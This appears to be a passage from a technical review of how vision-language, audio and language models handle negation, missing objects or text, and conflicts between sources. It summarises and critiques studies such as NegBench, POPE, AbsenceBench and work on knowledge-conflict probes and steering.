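Kang and colleagues think that single vectors cannot work, so they propose keeping the vectors for all the words and all the parts of the image. They compute the cosine similarity between every text token and every image patch, which gives a 30 by 197 grid. A small convolutional network detects local patterns in the grid and turns it into one score, while CLIP itself stays frozen.

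Words such as "no" and "left of" do not correspond to anything visible, so their rows in the grid are mostly noise. The researchers replace each of these rows with a random pattern that is always the same for that word. The network can then learn what the pattern for "no" means next to the row for "cat". In the training data for negation, the right and wrong captions contain the same words, as in "a dog but not a cat" and "a cat but not a dog", so the network has to use word order.

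When trained on COCO images, the method raised accuracy on NegBench's multiple-choice questions from 41.5 to 48.6 per cent for COCO and from 37.9 to 49.0 per cent for VOC2007. A version trained on computer-generated scenes did slightly worse than plain CLIP. SpaceVLM, using the same version of CLIP, reached 68.1 per cent for COCO and 78.5 per cent for VOC2007, so a remedy probably does not have to give up single vectors.

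The similarity maps helped much more with spatial relations than with negation, raising accuracy on one spatial test from 30.5 to 63.7 per cent. Kang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on negation to the difference between their template captions and NegBench's more natural ones. Another likely reason is that the maps preserve location, which an absent object does not have. To confirm that an image contains no cat, the network has to determine that none of the 197 patches matches the word "cat".

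The maps also require more computation. A search engine can store one CLIP vector per image and compare it quickly with any query, but this method needs a new grid and a pass through the network for every image–text pair. The method lowered accuracy at recognising flower species from 67.7 to 43.7 per cent.

### The same failure in sound

If affirmation bias comes from matching captions to things that are present, it should not be limited to pictures. Kuan and Lee tested this in *The Sound of Absence* (July 2026), using models that match recordings to descriptions such as "rain without thunder". Their test follows the design of NegBench and uses two collections of captioned recordings, AudioCaps and Clotho.

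The eight models failed in the same way as CLIP. When the correct description negated a sound, they chose it 0.2 to 1.1 per cent of the time on AudioCaps and 1.9 to 7.1 per cent of the time on Clotho, where guessing would give 25 per cent. On affirmative questions they scored 67 to 85 per cent on AudioCaps and 41 to 75 per cent on Clotho. WAVE-7B, which is built on a multimodal language model, did better than most of the eight on the other questions but scored only 0.9 and 5.3 per cent on the negated ones. Building embeddings on a more capable text model is therefore not enough to make them register what a description excludes.

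To find the cause, Kuan and Lee made 1,000 pairs of recordings that differed only in whether a particular sound was present, and tested five versions of CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP. Changing "with thunder" to "with no thunder" moved the text vector only 30 per cent as far as replacing one sound with another. They also kept the sounds the same and changed which one the description negated, a comparison missing from the negation probe for CLIP. The vectors for these descriptions had an average similarity of 0.70, against 0.58 when one of the sounds was replaced. A pure bag of words would have given identical vectors, so CLAP's vectors do reflect which sound is negated, but only weakly.

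With an affirmative description, CLAP scored the recording that contained the sound 0.072 higher than the one without it. The negated description should have reversed the order, but the recording with the sound still scored 0.018 higher. The word "no" reduced the gap by about three quarters, much as "not" shifts Llama toward the right answer without always changing the answer it gives.

Kuan and Lee tried a correction similar to SpaceVLM's, subtracting 0.2 times the vector for the excluded sound from the vector for the full description. This raised WAVE-7B's overall multiple-choice accuracy by 11.0 points on AudioCaps and 10.2 on Clotho, but the other models' accuracy changed by between −0.7 and 3.5 points, and retrieval barely improved. They conclude that the flaw lies deep in the geometry of the embeddings. SpaceVLM's much larger gains suggest a simpler explanation. The vector for "rain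 without thunder" already leans towards thunder, whereas SpaceVLM starts from the equivalent of "rain" alone.

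## Missing objects, missing images and missing text

The caption "a dog and no cat" mentions the missing cat, but a photograph without a cat contains no such marker, and neither does a document with a deleted paragraph. A model can detect that something is missing only by comparing the input with something else, such as a question, an expectation from training or an earlier copy of the document.

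### Units that respond to a missing concept

Take the absence unit described at the start, with its constant input (or bias) of 1, but with a weight of −2 from the cat detector $c$:

$$z = 1 - 2c.$$

On the dog photograph, the detector's output $c$ is 0, so $z = 1$. If a cat is half hidden behind the dog and $c$ rises to 0.4, $z$ drops to 0.2. If the cat is in full view, $c = 1$ and $z = -1$. The usual tools for explaining units would not reveal the cat's role.

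Attribution methods divide a unit's activation among the pixels of an image. Integrated Gradients, one of the best known, compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x_0$, often a black image, and gives each pixel $i$ a share $A_i$ such that

$$\sum_i A_i = z(x) - z(x_0).$$

The black image has no cat either, so $z$ is 1 for both images and the shares add up to 0. If nothing in the dog photograph excites the cat detector, each pixel's share is 0, and the map is blank even though the unit is at its maximum. On a photograph of a cat, the shares add up to −2 and fall on the cat. Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend also computing attributions on images from other classes. Even then, many methods show only the size of each share, without the minus sign.

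Feature visualisation, which searches for the image that excites a unit the most, fails for the same reason that naming sparse-autoencoder entries does. Any image without a cat gives this unit its maximum value of 1. A search for the image that excites it least would return an image of a cat.

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small network modelled on motion detection in fruit flies. One output was rightward motion minus leftward motion. The standard methods highlighted only the rightward motion. To find the leftward motion, the researchers had to look for what suppressed the output.

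The patch experiment on VGG19 also worked on ResNet-50, another image classifier. The suppressing patches lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.03, while random patches lowered it only to 0.16. The effect was weaker in ViT-B/16, a transformer, where the average fell from −0.14 to −0.24 with suppressing patches and to −0.18 with random ones.

Hesse and colleagues used skin photographs to show how a missing concept can affect a model's decisions. They trained a classifier on images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did, then applied an existing method to stop the model from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The model then recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17 per cent of those with one, presumably because it still used a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. When the training also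 penalised the patch's negative effect on the "malignant" score, the second figure rose to 43 per cent, although the model clearly still relied on the patch to some extent.

These classifiers learned in advance which absences matter, but a model that answers questions has to handle anything the user names, including things nobody would expect in the picture.

### Testing models on objects that are not there

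A vision-language model hallucinates an object when it describes or confirms one that is not in the image. POPE, a standard test, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Half of the objects are present and half are absent. The absent objects are chosen at random in one version, are common objects in another, and in the "adversarial" version are objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. LLaVA-v1.5, a widely studied open model, correctly rejects 88.6 per cent of the random objects, 81.7 per cent of the common ones and 68.8 per cent of the adversarial ones. The model seems to rely partly on what usually appears in such scenes, which can also cause errors when an image contradicts what it has learned.

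CHAIR, another common test, has a model describe an image freely and counts the objects in the description that are not on a list of what the image contains.

### Neurons that distinguish present from absent words

In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in LLaVA-v1.5 whose activity indicates whether the image contains what a word refers to. They built 600 pairs of images that differ only in a subject, an action or an object. In one pair, a dog lies in a meadow in one image and on a bed in the other. Each image comes with two yes-or-no questions, one about the meadow and one about the bed, so "bed" is present for one image and absent for the other. A neuron that responds only to the word "bed" would therefore respond the same way to both images.

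LLaVA correctly answered 95.2 per cent of the questions whose answer was "yes" but only 48.0 per cent of those whose answer was "no". On open questions, however, such as what a dog was lying on, it was right 88.6 per cent of the time. The model could usually identify the meadow under the dog, but it often answered "yes" when asked whether the dog was lying on a bed.

For each MLP neuron, the researchers compared its activations at present and absent words. They divided the range of activations into bins and calculated a sensitivity score,

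$$S = 1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k\, q_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of present words whose activation falls in bin $k$, and $q_k$ is the same share for absent words. A neuron that behaves identically for both scores 0, and one whose activations never overlap scores 1. If a neuron is high for 10 per cent of present words and 90 per cent of absent ones, with just two bins, it scores $1 - 2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.4$.

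The score ignores the direction of the difference. A neuron that becomes less active for absent words can score as highly as one that becomes more active, but only the second encodes absence by Hesse and colleagues' definition. Kim and colleagues show high-scoring neurons that become more active for absent words, whether the word is "woman" or "boy". They also found that two different absent words produced more similar patterns across these neurons than the same word did when present and when absent.

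The most sensitive neurons were in the middle layers. Kim and colleagues took the top 100 from each of layers 8 to 16, or 900 of the model's 352,256 MLP neurons, and changed their activations at the meaningful words in the question. Accuracy on questions whose answer was "no" started at 48.0 per cent, fell to 41.5 per cent when the activations were set to zero, and rose to 50.5 per cent when they were doubled. For 900 random neurons, accuracy was 48.5 per cent with zeroing and 47.7 per cent with doubling. Accuracy on questions whose answer was "yes" stayed between 95 and 96 per cent throughout.

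This is causal evidence, but the effect is modest. With the neurons turned off, the model still rejected 41.5 per cent of the absent things, so most of this ability must come from elsewhere. Random neurons are also a fairly weak control, because most of them probably have little effect on any answer. A better comparison would be neurons that are equally active and influential but insensitive to absence.

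### A detector that says "no" more often

Kim and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the sensitive neurons. They replaced the model's answer with "no" if the classifier flagged any word in the question as absent, and with "yes" otherwise. The table gives LLaVA's percentage accuracy before and after this change. The first row is for their own question set, part of which they used to train the classifier.

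| Questions | Answer "yes", before | Answer "yes", after | Answer "no", before | Answer "no", after | All, before | All, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired images | 95.2 | 89.5 | 48.0 | 77.5 | 71.6 | 83.5 |
| POPE, random | 90.7 | 78.7 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 89.7 | 88.1 |
| POPE, common | 90.7 | 78.7 | 81.7 | 95.7 | 86.2 | 87.2 |
| POPE, adversarial | 90.7 | 78.2 | 68.8 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 84.8 |

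On POPE, the detector wrongly rejects more than a fifth of the objects present in the picture, which would be a serious problem wherever absences are rare. It helps most where LLaVA too often accepts objects that are absent. For Qwen2-VL, a newer model that was already better at answering "no", the detector lowered overall accuracy on all three versions of POPE.

Raising the confidence threshold for LLaVA to answer "yes" could produce a similar trade-off without the detector. A fair test would raise the threshold until LLaVA's accuracy on present objects also fell to 78.7 per cent, then compare how many absent objects each method rejects. If the detector still rejected more, the neurons would contain information that LLaVA's answer does not use.

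Overall accuracy can mislead on SEED-Bench, a broader set of questions. Kim and colleagues split each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no questions, and "no" is the right answer to about three quarters of the resulting questions. Answering "no" every time would therefore score about 75 per cent. The detector raised LLaVA's accuracy in all nine categories, but never above 70.2 per cent.

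### Absence, mismatch or a coming "no"

The neurons could respond to the absence of the named thing, to any disagreement between the question and the image, or to the model being about to answer "no". Kim and colleagues scored the neurons only on questions that the model answered correctly, so the model always answered "no" when the named thing was absent and "yes" when it was present. This is the kind of perfect aliasing that Jayabahu describes.

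The detector's results make it unlikely that the neurons simply copy the final answer. LLaVA answered "no" to 48.0 per cent of the questions about absent things, whereas the detector flagged 77.5 per cent, so the detector must have flagged many words in questions that LLaVA answered "yes". The neurons could still provide evidence for answering "no", which other parts of the model outweigh, much as Llama's shortcut heads can outweigh its response to "not".

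Kim and colleagues also tested the detector on free descriptions, running it on each word as the model wrote it and replacing the words it flagged. On one of the CHAIR measures, this reduced hallucination from 65.2 to 49.4 per cent in InstructBLIP, but only from 60.0 to 58.6 per cent in LLaVA. The signal is therefore useful outside yes-or-no questions in some models, but hardly in LLaVA, whose neurons the researchers studied most closely.

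It is harder to tell whether the neurons respond to mismatch in general. A question about spatial relations can fail to match a picture even when everything it names is there. On SEED-Bench spatial-relation questions whose answer was "no", LLaVA's accuracy rose only from 14.0 to 16.1 per cent, and Qwen2-VL's fell from 33.1 to 27.6. This suggests that the detector mostly responds to missing things. However, InstructBLIP's accuracy rose from 37.7 to 57.5 per cent, perhaps only because it answered "no" more often to all questions.

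Questions about the photograph of a dog on grass could distinguish between the three possibilities. The table shows what each predicts for the neurons at the last word of the question.

| Question | Absence | Mismatch | Coming "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cat? | active | active | active |
| Is it true that there is no cat? | active | inactive | inactive |
| Is it false that there is a cat? | active | active | inactive |
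| Is the grass on top of the dog? | inactive | active | active |

Here "mismatch" means that the statement in the question does not fit the image. The researchers should also include the model's wrong answers, because in those cases the truth about the image differs from the answer the model is about to give.

Interventions could use the same questions. If the neurons signal absence, turning them off should move the answer to "Is there a cat?" towards "yes" and the answer to "Is it true that there is no cat?" towards "no". If they only promote the word "no", turning them off should move both answers towards "yes". The published interventions cannot distinguish these cases, because the correct answer to Kim and colleagues' questions is always "no" when something is absent.

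### The Los Alamos attention score

A model can also invent an object because its own description suggests one. After writing about a table with cups, it may add a bottle that is not in the picture. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, propose to detect this from attention weights. Their Prelim Attention Score, developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, measures how much attention an object word pays to the words that the model has already written. If the input has $m$ tokens and the object word is at position $k$, the score is

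$$s = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1} A^{(h)}_{k,j},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads in the layer and $A^{(h)}_{k,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$. A high score means that the word depends more on the earlier description and less on the image and the instructions.

Across three models and two sets of photographs, the score averaged an AUROC of 85.0 per cent. AUROC is the probability that an invented object scores higher than a real one, so chance is 50 per cent. The best earlier method, based on attention to the image, averaged 80.3 per cent. The new score needs no training and no extra runs of the model.

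The inventors' explanation of why the score works is less certain. They compute it in the first layer, before the model can do much to compare the word with the image. In that layer, attention to the instructions gives an AUROC of 84.7, compared with 83.5 for attention to the first input token and 82.1 for attention to the image. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues point out that the attention weights must add up to 1, so when one share rises the others tend to fall.

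A simpler cause could be the length of the description. If attention were spread evenly over 600 input tokens and the words written so far, those words would receive 3 per cent of it after 20 tokens and 14 per cent after 100. If models also invent more objects towards the end of a long description, which seems likely, the score would predict hallucinations even if the model used the image in the same way throughout. Comparing the score with a count of the words written so far would show how much the attention weights add to the prediction.

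Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tried a more direct test, replacing the image with others and measuring how much this changed how likely the model was to produce the object word. If "bottle" is just as likely with other images, the original image was not the reason the model produced it. The best version of this test averaged 82.2 and beat the attention score in one of the three models, but it requires an extra run for every substitute image.

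*Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), the laboratory's news release, reports that the team presented the score at a computer vision conference in June 2026 and suggests medical imaging as a possible use. The published tests cover only descriptions of everyday photographs, not answers to questions. The score measures what a word depends on, not whether the word is correct. A model can guess correctly that there is a bottle on the table, or rely on the image and still mistake a vase for a bottle.

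### Answers about an image that the model never received

Vision-language models often answer questions confidently about an image that nobody has supplied, which researchers call a mirage. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked whether this also happens when an image is supplied but the model does not use it.

They ran each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, they labelled its answer with the image as mirage-like. If the model said it was uncertain or could not answer without the image, they labelled its answer with the image as non-mirage. They left out cases where the model gave two different confident answers. The labels are imperfect, because a model may use the image properly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it.

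The researchers paraphrased each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image but different labels, to keep probes from relying on the topic alone. On such pairs from VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, linear probes on the residual stream scored 75.0 per cent for Ovis2.5-2B and 72.0 per cent for Qwen3-32B-VL. A classifier given only the words of the answers scored 61.9 and 59.1 per cent. On two sets of exam-style questions, the probes beat the text classifier by between 1 and 12 points. The activations probably contain some information beyond the wording, but in some cases very little.

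Probes on the difference between the activations with and without the image did far better, reaching 97.4 and 96.0 per cent on VQA-RAD, but the labels came from comparing the answers from those same two runs. If one answer is a description of a scan and the other is a statement that there is none, the activations will differ. These probes may therefore be recovering the labelling rule rather than an internal sign that the model ignored the image.

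Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In some cases the text of the question gives away the answer. In others the model forms a false picture internally and answers as if it had seen it. To measure the help from the text, they compare the log-probability of the correct answer $a^*$ given the question $Q$ with its log-probability given an empty prompt $Q_\emptyset$:

$$\mathrm{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset).$$

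In Ovis, the averages were 1.20 and 0.30 for the two sets of exam-style questions but −0.41 for VQA-RAD, where mirages were still common. The paper argues that, since the text did not help on VQA-RAD, the model may have relied on an imagined scan.

A model can also give a stock answer without forming a false picture of the scan. VQA-RAD has many yes-or-no questions, and a model that usually answers "no" when asked about pneumonia will give the same answer with or without the scan. The researchers present the two kinds as a hypothesis and call their evidence correlational. To support the hypothesis, they would need to find the supposed false picture in the activations and show that changing it changes the details of the answer.

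### Deleted passages

Text offers a cleaner test because an experimenter who deletes a line knows exactly what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about 10 per cent of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which were missing. The 4,302 examples are poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The score is F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model finds with the share of its reported lines that are missing. A model that copies out the whole document therefore scores badly.

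The best model, Gemini-2.5-flash with extended reasoning, scored 87.3 per cent on poems, 95.4 on numbers and 30.9 on code, for an average of 71.2. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3. A simple program could do the task perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line.

Models were much better at finding added lines than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted sentences from Harry Potter, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 per cent on poems and at least 86.2 per cent on code. Such sentences stand out in code even without the original for comparison. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used added lines that resembled the rest of the document, and newer models still found nearly all of them in code changes.

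### Whether attention has nothing to attend to

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the attention mechanism. The output of an attention head is

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here the head compares its query vector $q$ with each token's key vector $k_j$ to determine how much it attends to token $j$. The vector $v_j$ is the information the head takes from that token, and $d$ is the number of entries in $q$. A deleted line has no $k_j$ or $v_j$ in the copy, so the head can't attend to it there.

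To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3 per cent, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama-4-Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. A row of underscores also helped, but less. The result fits their explanation, but the marker also reveals where every gap is, which is most of what the model was supposed to find. Even with the marker, Claude scored only 64.9 per cent on code, so noticing the gap cannot be the only difficulty.

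The explanation also does not easily account for the added lines. To recognise an added line by comparison, a model has to register that the original contains no match for it, which is also an absence. The order of the documents may explain the difference. Each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, and the original comes first. When the model reaches an added line in the copy, it can look back at the original and find no match. But it processes a deleted line before it has seen the copy, where the only trace of the deletion is that, say, line 4 follows line 2.

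Putting the shortened copy before the full original would test whether the problem is the order in which models read or a general inability to represent absence. The deleted lines would then be extra lines in the second document, as in the insertion test. If scores rose to the level of that test, reading order would be the problem. Fu and colleagues moved the instructions to the end of the prompt, which made most results worse, but did not report swapping the documents.

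### The newest scores

The published scores are old for this field. In June 2026, the project page for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still ranked Gemini-2.5-flash first and listed none of the newer models. Tong and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku on similar deletions in contracts, code changes and mathematics problems, and in May 2026 described performance as still far from the ceiling. GPT-5.2 was the best of the three in most settings. Later models may do considerably better.

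The task changes when a model can use code, because a program can then do the comparing. A May 2026 entry on the benchmark site Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* page lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, at 98.6 per cent on poems and 100 on numbers when it works through code. Its score on code changes was only 44.7, which is surprising because a line-by-line comparison should solve that task. The remaining errors may have more to do with how the system extracts or formats the lines than with noticing absences. High scores obtained this way would be little evidence about the model's activations.

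### When there is no original to compare with

In practice, models usually aren't given a complete copy of what a document should contain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied language models that check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultation. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a model scored the flawed note lower. The eight models did so 79 to 94 per cent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but 50 to 63 per cent of the time when a fact had been omitted, where chance is 50 per cent. Doctors in a separate study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difference may be specific to the models.

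Telling a model to look harder for omissions mostly makes it report more of them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave models lists of acceptable answers to review. The models proposed about 1.1 unnecessary additions per complete list, but when two items were missing, they found them only 10 to 15 per cent of the time. More capable models were more likely to add items but no better at finding the missing ones.

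It helps to name the candidates. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one. This turns a vague question about what is missing into a series of questions about what is there. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) does the same for skipped steps in a video. If the instructions have $K$ steps and the system has detected the set $\hat S$, the omissions are

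$$\hat O = \{1, \ldots, K\} \setminus \hat S.$$

The system finalizes its list of missing steps only when the video ends, because a step may still occur late. It needs only reliable detectors for each step and a list of expected steps, not an internal signal for absence.

For clinical notes, this approach is still far from reliable. Fox and colleagues' step-by-step system flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 per cent of the complete ones. A single prompt for the same procedure flagged 36.9 and 6.2 per cent. Both failed when a fact missing from one section appeared in another. In one example, the physical examination section no longer included a critical finding, but the doctor's conclusions still referred to it, so a check for the finding still found it in the note.

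## Contradictions between statements, sources and memory

A contradiction is in one respect easier for a model to handle than a deleted line, because the model has access to both sides, either in its input or in its weights, while a deleted line leaves no tokens to attend to. If a passage says that the capital of Spain is Seville, a model that learned "Madrid" in training can represent both answers at once. It is less clear whether the model also represents that they disagree.

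Researchers call these cases knowledge conflicts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeats the usual classification, in which a text contradicts the model's memory, two texts contradict each other, or the model's memory contradicts itself. An image can also contradict a text or the model's memory, and someone can insert a word into the model's reply that differs from the one the model was about to produce.

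### Holding two answers and registering that they differ

An observer who can read both answers from the activations can see that they conflict, even if nothing in the network compares them. To find out whether the network does compare them, it helps to know what a linear probe could do if it did not.

Suppose that a question has only two possible answers, Madrid and Seville. Let $m$ be 1 if the model remembers Madrid and −1 if it remembers Seville, and let $c$ record in the same way what the passage says. If the activations hold the two answers along separate directions and nothing else, a linear probe can only compute

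$$w_m m + w_c c + b.$$

A probe detects conflict only if this sum is positive for $(m, c) = (1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and negative for $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Adding the first two cases gives $2b > 0$, and adding the last two gives $2b < 0$, so no such probe exists. A linear probe that detects conflict in balanced data must therefore be using something beyond the two answers.

The balance is essential because if the model's stored answer is always Madrid, the passage says Seville in every conflict, and the probe can detect the conflict from $c$ alone. Real experiments have a similar problem, since the model's memory is usually right and the conflicting passages are usually false.

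Steering can mislead in another way. Making the model answer "Madrid" instead of "Seville" changes which source it follows, but boosting one answer would be enough to do that. A signal for the conflict itself should affect behaviour that depends on the disagreement, such as whether the model warns the user that the passage looks wrong.

### A text against what the model remembers

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, first asked Llama3-8B each question without a passage to get its answer from memory. They then supplied a passage that supported either that answer or a different one. They tested whether a linear probe could distinguish the two cases using the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

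The probe performed at chance in the early layers and began to detect the conflict around layer 8 of 32. Its accuracy reached about 90 per cent at layers 13 and 14, then declined slightly. Llama2-7B showed the same trend. From layer 14 onwards, probes on the separate outputs of the attention and MLP blocks did much worse than probes on the residual stream, which suggests that the later layers add little new information about the conflict.

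A second probe, trained only on conflicting passages, predicted whether the model would follow the passage or its memory. This probe improved until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model detects the conflict first and chooses a source afterwards. But the gap between the two probes is only two or three layers, and a probe may work best at a different layer from the one where the model uses the information.

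The questions cover many subjects, so the probe could not have inferred the labels from any single answer. But the main results use NQSwap, whose makers created conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. The probe might therefore respond to a name that does not fit the words around it, whatever the model would have answered. One control would be to run the same passages through two models, one trained to recall Madrid as the answer and the other Seville. A probe that detects conflict should respond to the Seville passages in the first model and the Madrid passages in the second, whereas a probe that detects odd text should respond to the same passages in both.

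Later work concentrated on changing which source the model follows. Zhao and colleagues developed SPARE, which steers Llama3-8B through sparse-autoencoder entries in layers 13 to 16. *REAL* (2025) chose layers by how well a trained readout worked on each, which added layers 5, 11 and 12 to SPARE's set. It reports substantial gains in exact-match accuracy on NQSwap and Macnoise, another set of conflicting passages. Zhao and colleagues' probes first detected conflict after layer 5, so steering at layer 5 may act on something that precedes any comparison, such as how much weight the model will give the passage.

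The most direct test of a conflict probe's direction is in code generation, where *That's Deprecated!* (2025) steered models along the probe's weights. The success rate depended on the task and on whether the researchers were steering towards the model's memory or towards the prompt. Steering towards memory worked better when it concerned knowledge that appeared often in training, while steering towards the prompt worked better on a task about less familiar knowledge.

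The paper attributes this to how firmly the model learned the information, which is also what a contest between two answers would produce. If memory supports its answer with strength $s_m$ and the prompt supports the other with strength $s_c$, a push of size $\alpha$ towards memory succeeds when

$$s_m + \alpha > s_c.$$

The stronger the memory, the smaller the push it needs. So the probe's direction can change the outcome without representing the conflict.

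*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), from October, presents a single steering direction that works across several kinds of conflict and can favour either source. It is the average difference between two activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[h(p_i, q_i) - h(q_i)\bigr].$$

Here $h(q_i)$ is the activation for a question alone, and $h(p_i, q_i)$ is the activation for the same question after a conflicting passage. Only the second prompt contains a passage, so $v$ also includes the effect of having any passage to read, even one that agrees with the model. Such a direction could make a model rely more on passages in general, which would explain why it works for different conflicts. To remove this effect, the researchers would have to subtract the activations for a passage that supports the remembered answer.

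Some methods don't look for a conflict signal. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) trains a classifier on how much attention the model gives the passage. The assumption is that a model that strays from the passage is more likely to be in conflict with it, so the method gives the passage more influence over the answer in those cases. Because this external classifier infers conflict from the model's reliance on one source, it could easily miss a conflict in a model that has stored "Madrid" but follows the false passage closely.

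Answers from memory and answers from context don't always come from fixed parts of the network. *Memory vs. Context?* describes a 2025 study in which "context heads" and "memory heads" could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, and the combined effect of several interventions was not simply the sum of their separate effects.

When a text contradicts a model's memory, there is good evidence that researchers can read a signal related to the conflict and can influence whether the model follows the text or its memory. The evidence is thin that the signal they read is the same one they influence, or that it represents disagreement.

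### An image against what the model knows

When an image conflicts with what a model has memorised, the model usually follows the image. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) paired pictures of absurd scenes with unfinished sentences. One picture showed a wolf howling at the sun, with the text "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78 per cent from the text alone. Adding the picture lowered this to 17 per cent and raised "sun" to 26 per cent. Across 436 such items with pictures, the model gave the word from memory the higher probability only 27 per cent of the time.

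The researchers applied the logit lens to every attention head at the last token and selected the 20 heads that most favoured the remembered word and the 20 that most favoured the word from the picture. Both groups were mainly in the last layers. The picture heads gave about 60 per cent of their attention to the image, compared with just under 30 per cent for the memory heads and 22 per cent for the average head. The MLPs mostly favoured the remembered word.

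To test whether these heads affect the answer, Ortu and colleagues rescaled their attention at the last token:

$$A_{\text{image}} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{image}}, \qquad A_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1+\lambda)\,A_{\text{text}}.$$

The first change applies to the picture heads and the second to the memory heads, so a positive $\lambda$ favours memory and a negative one favours the picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, a positive $\lambda$ raised the share of remembered words from 27 per cent to as much as 74 per cent, and a negative one lowered it to as little as 16 per cent. In Gemma3-12B, the highest share was 83 per cent. Rescaling 100 random heads in the same way made no substantial difference.

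This is solid causal evidence that two sets of heads have opposite effects. Ortu and colleagues also argue that the model uses the picture heads specifically when the image conflicts with its knowledge. Their evidence is that suppressing these heads' attention to the image did not affect accuracy on POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects in photographs, although removing the image reduced accuracy to chance.

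But the picture heads may promote the name of whatever is in the image, whether or not there is a conflict. POPE would not reveal this, because its yes-or-no questions do not require the model to name anything. An ordinary picture of a wolf howling at the moon would be a better control. If the picture heads promote "moon" there as strongly as they promoted "sun" for the conflicting picture, they do not depend on a conflict.

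An observer can find the unexpected object by looking at where the picture heads attend. As the researchers removed more of the image patches these heads attended to most, LLaVA-NeXT went back to the remembered word more often, eventually about 80 per cent of the time. Removing random patches had little effect. However, the heads may attend to the sun because it is the answer they promote, and not because it is out of place.

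### Blue strawberries

The prompt in the wolf experiment did not specify which source the model should use. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) did specify the source in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They showed models 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour a strawberry usually is. Models answered the first question well, but they often answered the second with the colour in the picture. The table gives their percentage accuracy on the second question.

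| Model | Picture in the normal colour | Picture in the wrong colour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 95.1 | 17.7 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 95.7 | 55.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7 | 21.7 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 91.7 | 32.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 93.0 | 44.6 |

The researchers then kept only the pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly, and copied activations at the last token from one question's run into the other's. The heads with a strong effect made up 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of all heads and were mostly in the second half of the network. Setting their outputs to zero switched 68 to 96 per cent of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but switched only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of the answers about the visible colour.

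Lietzow and colleagues conclude that a model answers from the image by default, and that it answers from memory only when these heads override the image. Some of the heads seem to control which information reaches the last token, while others write the colour word into the residual stream.

Part of the effect could come from the word "usually". If some of the heads carry that word's influence on the answer, removing them would make the model answer as if asked only for the colour of the strawberry, to which "blue" is a reasonable reply. This would not explain the heads that write the colour word.

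The comparison cannot reveal a signal for the conflict itself. Both runs use the same blue strawberry, so a unit that represents the odd colour would be active in both, and copying its activation from one run to the other would change nothing. Finding such a unit would require keeping the question fixed and comparing a blue strawberry with a red one. The study found a mechanism that selects a source, which could work just as well if nothing in the model represented the disagreement between sources.

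A caption can also contradict an image, as when "there is a cat" appears next to a photograph of a dog. Ortu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hua, Yun and Pavlick in which particular attention heads influenced whether a model followed the image or the caption. This result is again about which source the model follows. The neurons that respond to words for things absent from the image are closer to a mismatch signal, because their activity depends on how the word compares with the image.

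### Two statements in one text

If a text contains "The dog is asleep" followed by "The dog is awake", a model can register the contradiction only once it reaches the second sentence.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes conflicting evidence, using linear separability to find where in the network the conflict first becomes detectable. Some types of conflict were easier to detect than others. The types ranked in the same order in GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model from another developer, and the pattern across layers was similar.

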